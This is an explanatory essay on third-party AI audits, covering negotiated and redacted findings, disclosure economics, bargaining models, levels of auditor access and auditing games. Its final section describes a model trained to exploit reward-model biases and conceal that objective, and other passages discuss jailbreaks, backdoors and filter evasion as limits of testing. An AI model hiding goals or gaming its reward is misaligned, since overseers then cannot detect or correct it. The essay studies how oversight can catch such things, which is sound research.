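# Information asymmetry and the binding force of negotiated findings in third-party AI audits

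## What an AI audit finding is and how it is agreed

An AI audit is a check of an AI developer's claims, systems or practices by a body outside the company. It produces a finding, which is a conclusion about a system or practice, with a scope, a date and supporting evidence. In a typical example from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the auditor tested a system for three weeks through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

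Four parties have a stake in a sentence like that. The developer builds the system and holds most of the information about it. The auditor, often called an evaluator where the work is mainly testing, needs the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public product. A regulator with the right powers can demand access that an auditor has to request. The draft EU evaluation rules analysed by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group on AI risk, would extend regulators' access to cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. The public, which here includes users, insurers, investors and businesses that build on the model, lives with the consequences and sees the least information.

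The developer knows things relevant to the finding that the auditor does not know and may not know to ask about, which economists call information asymmetry. The developer also controls access and can often veto publication. The public then sees a negotiated finding, one whose scope, evidence, wording or release the two sides have agreed on. The finding may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the text what the two sides removed during negotiation, and they seldom see the terms that determine who is obliged to act on it.

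### What counts as an audit

The word "audit" has a looser meaning in AI than in accounting. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system or organisation. An "assessment" may involve either or both. An "audit" is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation to give others assurance. Their full definition of frontier AI auditing also requires deep access to non-public information, and by that definition the practice did not yet exist in December 2025. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes an evaluation, meaning a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgement that may also rest on documents and interviews.

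Some observers took METR, a research organisation that supplies many of the public examples, for an auditor after it examined GPT-4 and Claude in pilot exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR later clarified that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to deploy. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 work, which METR quotes, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further) and never had the final version, whose improvements included better problem-solving.

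### Four kinds of exercise

Testing a model is the most common kind of outside scrutiny. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also received the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers), a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire.

In a review of a developer's own risk report, the company assembles the evidence and makes the argument, and the outsider criticises both. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI arranged a similar review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company trained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make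 it. The company then asked outsiders to criticise the method, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat the work.

An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In August 2026, for example, METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident largely determines the question to be investigated, which leaves less room to narrow it in advance.

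The broadest audits cover a whole company. METR (2025) announced that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI systems for each company as a whole, whereas earlier work had focused on single models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security, internal use of models and how a company makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes outsiders who generate facts from those who analyse evidence that somebody else generated. Dangerous-capability tests generate facts, while METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report analysed evidence. Testers may use the wrong version of the model or a poor setup. Even a reviewer who reasons correctly may reach a wrong conclusion because the evidence is incomplete.

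### From contract to reliance

Most exercises that use non-public information begin with a contract, which Brundage and colleagues describe as usually bespoke and confidential. According to excerpts OpenAI has published from its own contract, an evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research and publication, provided that it discloses no confidential information and first gets OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so the auditor's results are confidential from the start. The parties also fix the scope around this time, when the gap in knowledge between them is widest. The developer has seen its internal test results and knows which models its staff use but customers never see. The auditor has to choose its questions without this information, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors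 to remain free to change the scope midway.

The developer then gives the auditor access, which may be limited to sending inputs and reading outputs or may extend to the model's internals and the company's records. In either case, the developer knows how closely the version under test matches the one it will deploy. In the least demanding kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor largely takes the company's word for such things; in the next kind up, the auditor verifies the match. The developer also tends to know how to get the best performance out of its own model. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. An evaluator with a smaller token budget or a poor setup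 would have reported a weaker model. OpenAI says that it now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting maximum performance from its models.

The auditor then gathers evidence, some of it from sources other than tests. In its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) listed three forms of non-public evidence, namely existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The materials included a draft internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, which a company trying to conceal problems would be unlikely to volunteer, but Anthropic still knew what other internal materials existed. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. To that extent,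 the finding rested on attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At that level, they say, an auditor cannot detect intentional concealment, undisclosed systems or gaps between documents and actual practice.

The auditor usually shares a private draft with the developer first. METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. For Opus 4.6, the text under review also changed. METR reviewed Anthropic's version of 11 February 2026 and another received on 3 March, then published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Comments from the developer can improve a finding because the developer is best placed to spot factual errors. But it now knows both the auditor's conclusion and the facts the auditor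 missed, and it has a reason to supply only the facts that soften the conclusion. It may also leave errors in its favour uncorrected. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. That would expose pressure on the wording but not what the company left unsaid.

Redaction, the removal of specified information before publication, creates a second information gap, between the two parties and the reader. Lucas Sato, replying for METR to a question about its GPT-5 report, listed what had been removed: details and specific language of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context around the interim report. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. Readers have to take that on trust, though a list of what is missing is much better than no list. For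 the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, so an outsider had at least checked them. Even then, the developer knows best whether it wants a passage removed for security, for commercial reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

Publication often needs the developer's consent. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a note at the top of the post. OpenAI says such reviews are meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. Its contract excerpts treat the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date as confidential. A finding about a model that OpenAI never releases would therefore still need its permission, at least until another exception applied. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets,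 but several generations of models appear in that time. The developer also knows which findings it has declined to approve, information the public lacks because it sees only the published ones.

In the last stage, reliance, a customer signs a contract, an insurer sets a premium or an official closes a file based on the finding. By then the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies frequently update systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them.

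### Four senses of "binding"

People who ask whether an audit is binding may be asking whether the contract binds the parties to each other, whether the developer has promised to act on the result, whether a law attaches consequences to it, or whether third parties treat it as settled evidence.

Contractual force is the most common kind in the cases above, and it mostly binds the auditor. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require the evaluator to keep information confidential and to seek approval, but they do not require OpenAI to change a product because of a result. A promise to act on results would fill that gap. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to define in advance what they will do at each level of a quantified result. The arrangement in the gpt-oss review was weaker, because OpenAI decided which recommendations to follow. It adopted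 some, recorded which ones, and gave its reasons for leaving out the rest.

An audit finding has legal consequences only if a legislature or regulator provides for them, and Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators consider statutory audits whose results are used in enforcement. Aviation already attaches such consequences, since an organisation whose changes take it outside the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. A finding can carry weight as evidence without anyone's formal approval. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and public agencies to rely on shared audits instead of making their own inquiries, and developers to present them in court as evidence of reasonable care. If enough people use a finding in this way, it becomes hard to displace, whatever the audit contract says.

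A finding can have any one of these without the others. METR's early GPT-4 work had contractual force but, by METR's account, no formal role in the decision to deploy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement", so DeepSeek had made no promise to METR and had no draft to approve. Anyone may still cite the results as evidence. A law could compel a company to repair a fault that most experts doubt exists.

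### Reliable, contestable, reopenable

Whether a finding is binding is separate from whether it deserves to be. A finding is reliable if the evidence supports it for the stated scope and date, and if the auditor would still have made it knowing what the developer knew at the time. The second condition is hard to meet, and an auditor can rarely show that it holds.

A finding is contestable if someone outside the agreement can dispute it on the evidence and get an answer. Critics need published details of the evaluation to do this, because without them they can doubt the finding but can't show that it is wrong. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it. OpenAI's playbook calls for much the same,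 including the exact system tested, the budget and the checks on validity, subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

A finding is reopenable if someone has the authority and access to re-examine it and to amend or withdraw it. METR promised to publish an updated review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report if the public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. METR (2026) made the same promise when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. In both cases the trigger is a change in Anthropic's text, so a discovery about the model itself would not require an update. Brundage and colleagues propose a wider trigger, under which each finding lists the conditions it depends on and lapses automatically when a key condition fails.

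Reopening a finding can uncover two different faults, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. In March, an auditor tests the filter a developer uses to block requests to its chatbot for help with nerve agents. Of 100 attempts to get past the filter, 2 succeed, and the auditor reports that it stops nearly all attacks. In September, an independent researcher gets 40 out of 100 attempts through.

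Suppose the filter never worked properly outside English, and the auditor tested only in English. The researcher's attacks would also have succeeded in March, so the finding was an understatement, meaning that it made the risk look smaller than it was on the date of the audit. The term describes the size of the error and does not imply dishonesty, so it applies even if the developer's engineers did not know about the weakness. Now suppose the filter worked in every language in March, and the developer replaced it with a cheaper one in June. The March finding was right when the auditor made it, and the later change was a deterioration. An understatement requires a correction to the March report and a warning to everyone who has relied on it since. After a deterioration, the March report can stand as a record of March, but users need a new test and the date on which the old result stopped applying.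 The researcher's 40 successes are consistent with either case, so to tell which happened, someone has to see the history of changes to the filter, which the developer keeps.

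## How unequal information weakens a favourable finding

In the chatbot filter example, an auditor who tested only in English would have written the same clean report (one that states no serious flaw) whether or not the filter failed in other languages. How much a clean report should reassure a reader depends on how likely the audit was to find an existing flaw, and the developer can usually judge that better than the reader can.

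### What a reader can infer from a clean report

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a system has a serious flaw, and let d be the probability that the audit detects the flaw if it exists. Assume that the auditor raises no false alarms, so that every sound system gets a clean report. Clean reports then cover the flawed systems that the audit missed, a share p(1 − d) of all systems, and the sound ones, a share 1 − p. The chance that a flaw remains despite a clean report is the share of missed flaws among all clean reports:

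P(flaw | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Take 1,000 systems, of which 200 have a serious flaw, so that p = 20%.

| Detection probability d | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Clean reports | Chance that a clean report hides a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 20/820 = 2.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 900 | 100/900 = 11.1% |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 960 | 160/960 = 16.7% |

A clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the audit detects a flaw if one exists. Auditors seldom report d, and often nobody has measured it. If a reader would put the risk at 20% without an audit, and credits the audit with 90% detection when the true figure is 20%, they will believe the remaining risk is 2.4% when it is about 17%, hardly lower than before the audit.

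Only the detection rate among flawed systems matters here. Suppose developers of sound systems open their records fully, which would give an auditor a 90% chance of finding a flaw if one existed, while developers of flawed systems allow only enough access for a 20% chance. The sound systems would have passed anyway, so their developers' openness doesn't make the finding more reliable for a reader who sees only "no serious flaw found". The audits still miss 160 of the 200 flaws, and the chance that a system with a clean report is flawed is still 16.7%. If every report also described the auditor's access, the reader could tell the two groups apart.

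A second clean audit may lower the remaining risk substantially or not at all, depending on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. If each audit detects 50% of flaws and their misses are independent, a quarter of flaws escape both, and the second clean result lowers the risk from 11.1% to 5.9%. If both auditors rely on the same incomplete set of company documents, the second may miss exactly the flaws the first missed, which would leave the risk at 11.1%.

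The assumptions are crude, since flaws come in degrees and the prior, p, is a judgement. With 50% detection, a prior of 5% leaves a risk of 2.6%, while a prior of 50% leaves 33.3%. Allowing for false alarms makes less difference. If auditors wrongly fail 10% of sound systems, the 11.1% becomes 12.2%, because fewer sound systems receive clean reports. The formula is therefore better for comparing audits than for estimating the risk that remains after any one of them.

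### When unfavourable reports disappear

Now suppose that developers can block publication. Half of the 1,000 developers commission an audit that has a 50% chance of detecting a serious flaw, and flawed systems are as likely to be audited as sound ones. Of the 500 audited systems, 100 have a serious flaw, and the auditors catch 50. The developers suppress those 50 reports and publish the other 450.

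That leaves 550 developers with no published report. Of these, 500 never commissioned an audit, and 100 of those 500 have a system with a serious flaw. The other 50 are hiding an unfavourable result. So 150 of the 550, or 27.3%, have a serious flaw. If every report had to be published, only the 500 unaudited developers would have no report, and the figure would be 20%.

If each developer gets only one audit, the published reports are no worse than before, since 50 of the 450 are for flawed systems, again 11.1%. But if a developer can commission a second audit after a bad result and publish whichever is clean, a flawed system fails only when both auditors catch the flaw. If the audits are independent, three-quarters of flawed systems get a clean report, and the chance that a system with a clean report is flawed rises to 15.8%. A third attempt raises it to 17.9%, close to the 20% that a reader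 would assume without a report.

Companies have had this sort of control in practice. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of third-party audits, describes how the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the firm ORCAA, controlled its scope and publicised the results through its own public relations. Readers of HireVue's announcement would have had trouble estimating d, because the company had chosen what the auditor looked at.

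How strongly silence suggests a flaw also depends on how common audits are. If a share a of developers commission one, the chance that a silent developer has a flaw is p(1 − a + ad) / (1 − a + apd). With the same p and d, this chance is 57.9% when 90% of developers commission audits and 100% when all of them do, because then only developers with a bad report have not published one.

### Why silence ought to give a developer away

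That limiting case is close to a well-known result in economics, which implies that withholding information should not benefit the party that withholds it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the result with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague on the label but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by disclosing the number.

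Economists call this unravelling, because the silent group loses its best members first. Developers with excellent audits publish them to avoid being taken for average. Readers then expect less of those who stay silent, so developers with merely good audits publish too, and this continues until only the worst have nothing to gain from publishing. Disclosure doesn't have to be compulsory for this to happen, and readers don't need past experience with the developer.

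Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything left out is as unfavourable as the report allows, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of the observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a developer with 200 internal test results, facing an auditor with time to study 10, could hand over the 10 most reassuring without saying anything false. A suspicious auditor would treat the other 190 as no better than the weakest of the 10, but could not distinguish a developer whose eleventh-best result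 was nearly as good from one whose remaining results were alarming. Scepticism corrects for the selection on average but does not recover this detail. It also requires the auditor to know that there were about 200 results.

### Why silence often protects a developer

Unravelling depends on conditions that AI audits often fail to meet. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that antifraud law must be strong enough to confine sellers to truthful statements. Grossman's argument also assumes that anyone can check a statement afterwards at no cost. That works for the number of oranges in a box but not for a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", and a claim that a model is safe is more like the promise. For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman's remedy is a warranty against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down, since buyers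 can draw conclusions from a seller's refusal to offer full cover. Such a warranty is harder to write for an AI system when the harm falls on people who never bought it, or when nobody can trace the harm to the model.

Milgrom also requires that the buyer be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which may be the hardest condition for an AI audit to satisfy. Otherwise, the buyer cannot tell whether a missing result was withheld or never existed.

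*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. In one, investors' uncertainty about whether a manager has any news is enough to stop the unravelling, because a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none.

A small calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that audits score systems from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that half of all developers have an audit report, though readers can't tell which half. Readers assign each silent developer the average score of the silent group. Let t be the score at which a developer gains nothing either way from publishing. The silent group then contains the half of developers who have no report, with an average score of 50, and the developers whose reports fall below t, a share t/200 of the total,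 with an average of t/2. The score t must equal the average of the whole silent group:

t = [0.5 × 50 + (t/200)(t/2)] / [0.5 + t/200]

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41. Developers who score below 41 stay silent, and readers treat them as if they had scored 41, although their true average is about 21. If readers know that 90% of developers have a report, the threshold falls to 24. If they know that every developer has one, it falls to zero and the unravelling is complete.

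Readers benefit from knowing that an audit took place, even if they never see the result. Dye finds in a related model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has received information. A public register of audits that have begun would have this effect. Contracts that keep even their own terms confidential, like the one OpenAI has excerpted, tend to work against it, as do silent exit options like the one in METR's 2026 pilot.

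Some readers may not realise there is anything to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that some consumers have never considered. The larger the share of unaware consumers, the less likely the firm is to disclose. The parallel for AI would be a business customer who has never heard that the tested version of a model may differ from the deployed one. Even if suspicious about other things, that customer will draw no conclusion from a report that omits the subject.

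Buck describes a practical difficulty for assessors who apply the sceptical rule themselves. If they score a secretive company on their best guess, one that is doing worse than expected gains by staying secretive. If they assume the worst, outsiders can no longer take the scores at face value, and the company can tell its staff that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then said they found the ratings less credible or usable. In Grossman's model, such a low rating pushes a good company to disclose, but here it also gave people with inside knowledge a reason to discount the assessor.

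### Bargaining over a reported figure

The discussion so far covers whether the developer publishes a report whose content is fixed, but the developer and the auditor may also negotiate that content. According to *Essays on Experimental Audit Research* (van Elten, 2018), such negotiation is routine for company accounts because accounting standards can be unclear and some items depend on judgement. For example, to value goodwill (what a buyer paid for a business beyond its identifiable assets), managers estimate future cash flows and the auditor decides whether the estimates are reasonable.

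The classic model of this bargaining is in Antle and Nalebuff's *Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations* (1991). The model assumes that the client knows more than the auditor about the firm's performance, and that the auditor minds overstated and understated figures equally. Antle and Nalebuff conclude that, under these assumptions, an auditor never issues a conservative report, meaning one that errs on the low side, despite the profession's reputation for caution.

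A simplified game with those two assumptions shows how such a result can arise. The numbers and the order of moves are invented for this example.

1. The company's true income lies between 80 and 120. The client knows the exact value and wants the highest possible report. The auditor considers every value in the range equally likely.
2. The auditor proposes a figure.
3. The client accepts if the true income is at or below the proposal, since a closer look could only lower the figure. If the true income is higher, the client objects.
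4. An objection obliges the auditor to investigate, at a cost c, and to report the true income. If the client accepts, the proposal becomes the report and the auditor looks no further.

Suppose the auditor first proposes its best estimate of the company's income, 100. The client accepts only when the true income is between 80 and 100, which averages 90, so an accepted figure is 10 too high on average. The client's agreement is evidence that the company earned less than the auditor estimated, and an auditor who understands this will start with a lower figure.

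The more an investigation costs, the higher the auditor should open. Suppose the auditor's loss from an error is the square of its size, and an investigation costs c. Opening at 80 + w then gives an expected loss of w³/120 from overstatements plus c(1 − w/40) from investigations, and the total is lowest when w² = c. With c = 100, the auditor opens at 90, ten below its best estimate. The client accepts a quarter of the time, and the accepted figures are 5 too high on average. With c = 225, the auditor opens at 95, so the client accepts more often (37.5% of the time) and the average overstatement rises to 7.5.

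The final figure does not fall below the truth in either case, because the client contests every proposal that is too low. The auditor's caution affects only its opening position, and any error that remains after bargaining favours the client. *An Extension of Anile and Nallebuff's Conservatism and Auditor‐Client Negotiations* drops the assumption that the auditor loses equally from errors in both directions. In the simplified game, if the loss from overstatement becomes four times as large, the opening position with c = 100 falls from 90 to 85 and the average overstatement halves to 2.5.

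Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, reverses the asymmetry, so that the auditor knows better than the manager which accounting treatment is right. In Matsuno's example, the auditor's preferred value for an asset lies between 1 and 9, and the auditor will accept any report within 1 of it. If the auditor reveals that the value is 5, the manager reports 6, the most the auditor will accept. If the auditor says nothing, the manager does best to report 8, which the auditor rejects three times out of four. A vague hint works better, because a manager who is told only that the value lies between 5 and 7 does best to report 6, which is always acceptable and right on average.

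AI auditors also know things that developers don't, mainly their own test questions and how many failures they will accept. If an auditor tells a developer that a filter will pass with 5 successful attacks in 100, the developer may stop improving the filter once it reaches that level. But a developer given no guidance may not know what to fix.

Matsuno's model also helps interpret a long run of clean reports. More than 99% of American public companies receive an unqualified opinion on their accounts, the accounting equivalent of a clean report. If a fifth of those accounts had contained a serious error when the audit began, and none had been corrected during it, a 99% pass rate would mean that auditors caught only 5% of the errors. Matsuno suggests that auditors may instead have steered managers towards acceptable figures before the final decision. The pass rate alone does not show which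 explanation is right. For AI audits, a list of what the developer changed because of the audit would help readers distinguish a flaw the auditor missed from one the developer repaired.

### What carries over to AI audits

The bargaining model matches AI practice best on selective objection. Like the client in the model, a developer reading a draft may correct only the errors that count against it. If the developer doesn't object to a reassuring passage, that is therefore weak evidence that the passage is right, and auditors would do well to draft cautiously where they have little evidence.

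The investigation step fits AI audits poorly. In the simplified game, an objection always reveals the truth, so a client whose true income is below the proposal does not object. An AI auditor may need the developer's permission, staff and computing systems to check an objection. If the developer can object and also block the check, it can contest accurate criticism at little risk, and the auditor must either keep the criticism without proof or soften it on the developer's word. The developer then partly controls the cost c.

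AI audit findings are also rarely a single number. Even when a finding includes one, such as the 2 successful attacks out of 100 in the filter example, the auditor and developer can negotiate the wording around it, the version tested and the languages covered. A developer could accept a severe sentence about English in return for dropping the sentence that says nobody tested other languages. The auditor might count that as a victory, but readers would get a less accurate picture of the risk. Financial auditors can check a proposed figure against shared accounting standards, whereas AI auditors have less to appeal to when they disagree with a developer over whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

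AI auditors probably also face a weaker penalty for being wrong than financial auditors do. Matsuno notes that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, can sanction auditors who violate its standards. AI auditors work mostly under private contracts, with little settled law on what they owe to people who rely on their findings. In the simplified game, a weaker penalty for overstatement leads to a higher opening position and a more flattering report. Reputational damage may partly make up for the weaker penalty, but only if someone later discovers the error.

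Making AI auditors liable might not solve this. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, model organisations that buy certification for their statements. When organisations need certification whatever it costs, raising the certifiers' liability reduces outsiders' trust. Holding the organisation itself liable for misstatements strongly deters them and increases trust. If the result applies to AI, it favours penalising developers that give auditors false attestations, rather than penalising auditors more heavily.

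The auditor's power to refuse matters too. Van Elten had 240 students play a laboratory game in which an auditor negotiated with a manager on behalf of investors. Auditors who kept the same client for several rounds formed closer relationships and protected investors better, but this advantage disappeared when the rules gave them too little power over the client. A game played by students for laboratory stakes is very different from an audit of a frontier AI company. Still, a listed company needs an audit opinion, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its auditor's conclusion can often release the model without one.

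## Access to the model and to company records

An auditor's chance of detecting a flaw depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the categories of access that much later work uses, with some terms borrowed from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect the model's internals and change them, for example by fine-tuning. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which means information about how a company built and uses the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

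### What each kind of access can establish

A black-box test can prove that a flaw exists by producing one harmful answer, but it can't prove that there is no flaw, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is q, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^10,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.03%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 harmful answers a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. The calculation also covers only ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for the rare inputs that work. According to Casper and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that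 change its behaviour).

Black-box access also makes it hard to tell which part of a system produced a response. When the chatbot in the earlier filter example refuses to help with a nerve agent, the auditor cannot see whether the filter blocked the request or the model itself refused. If the filter is the only safeguard, anyone who gets past it gets an answer. Asking the model to explain its response is little help, since Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

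White-box access lets the auditor search for flaws more systematically. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to construct an input that makes the system fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, which is important because a small number of harmful training examples can undo much of a model's safety training. In some cases, white-box access can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers. But the methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and still under development.

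An auditor with a complete copy of the weights would still lack much of what the developer knows, such as its internal test results. The auditor needs company records for that, and they can also show where to test. In the filter example, a note that engineers had trained the filter only on English text would have led the auditor to test other languages right away. Records also save time, because fine-tuning a model properly can require code and settings that took the developer weeks or months to refine. But an auditor can't test anything with records alone, and they cover only what somebody at the company wrote down.

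### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines access to the model, access to information and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Confidence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; reasoning text; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; standing instructions to the model; the developer's statements about its internal tests; how well its filters perform | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; likely to find only obvious weaknesses |
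| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Non-public tool settings; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | More targeted and reliable results |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internals; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of training datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate results |

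The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks signatory companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

Evaluators have sometimes received less access than even the lowest level, AL1, specifies. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AL1 specifies 20 business days. The label "state of the art" is also generous for AL2, because Charnock and colleagues support it with separate precedents from several years. For example, one company offered fine-tuning, and others shared details of their safety filters with government institutes. These precedents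 do not show that any single evaluator received everything in AL2. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried the white-box access in AL3 on a closed model.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a short examination of one system to permanent verification of everything the company does.

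| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Confidence claimed | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; reasoning text; some internal information about the system | Some confidence that there are no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
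| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Several sources of error ruled out, including cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Conclusion "highly likely to be true" | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
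| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

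AL3 and AAL-3 have similar names but are very different. An evaluator with AL3 access for five weeks could study the internals of one model in detail. AAL-3 requires a commitment of several years, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any part of the company. A developer could truthfully advertise "level 3 access" for an exercise in which the evaluator learned little about the company's other models or how it makes decisions.

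Neither scale has a measured detection rate. "Highly likely to be true" is a judgement about audits that nobody has yet carried out. To estimate the detection probability d, researchers need cases where somebody knows the right answer.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Auditing games provide such cases. One group trains a model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

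*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, an auditing game at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the automated system that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed despite extensive efforts.

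The fourth team could only question the model, whose training had prepared it for questions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the other teams' success largely to the samples of training data. If that is right, outside-the-box access mattered more than the view of the model's internals. The game can't confirm this, because the successful teams all had both. With only four teams, the result could also be chance. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only API access.

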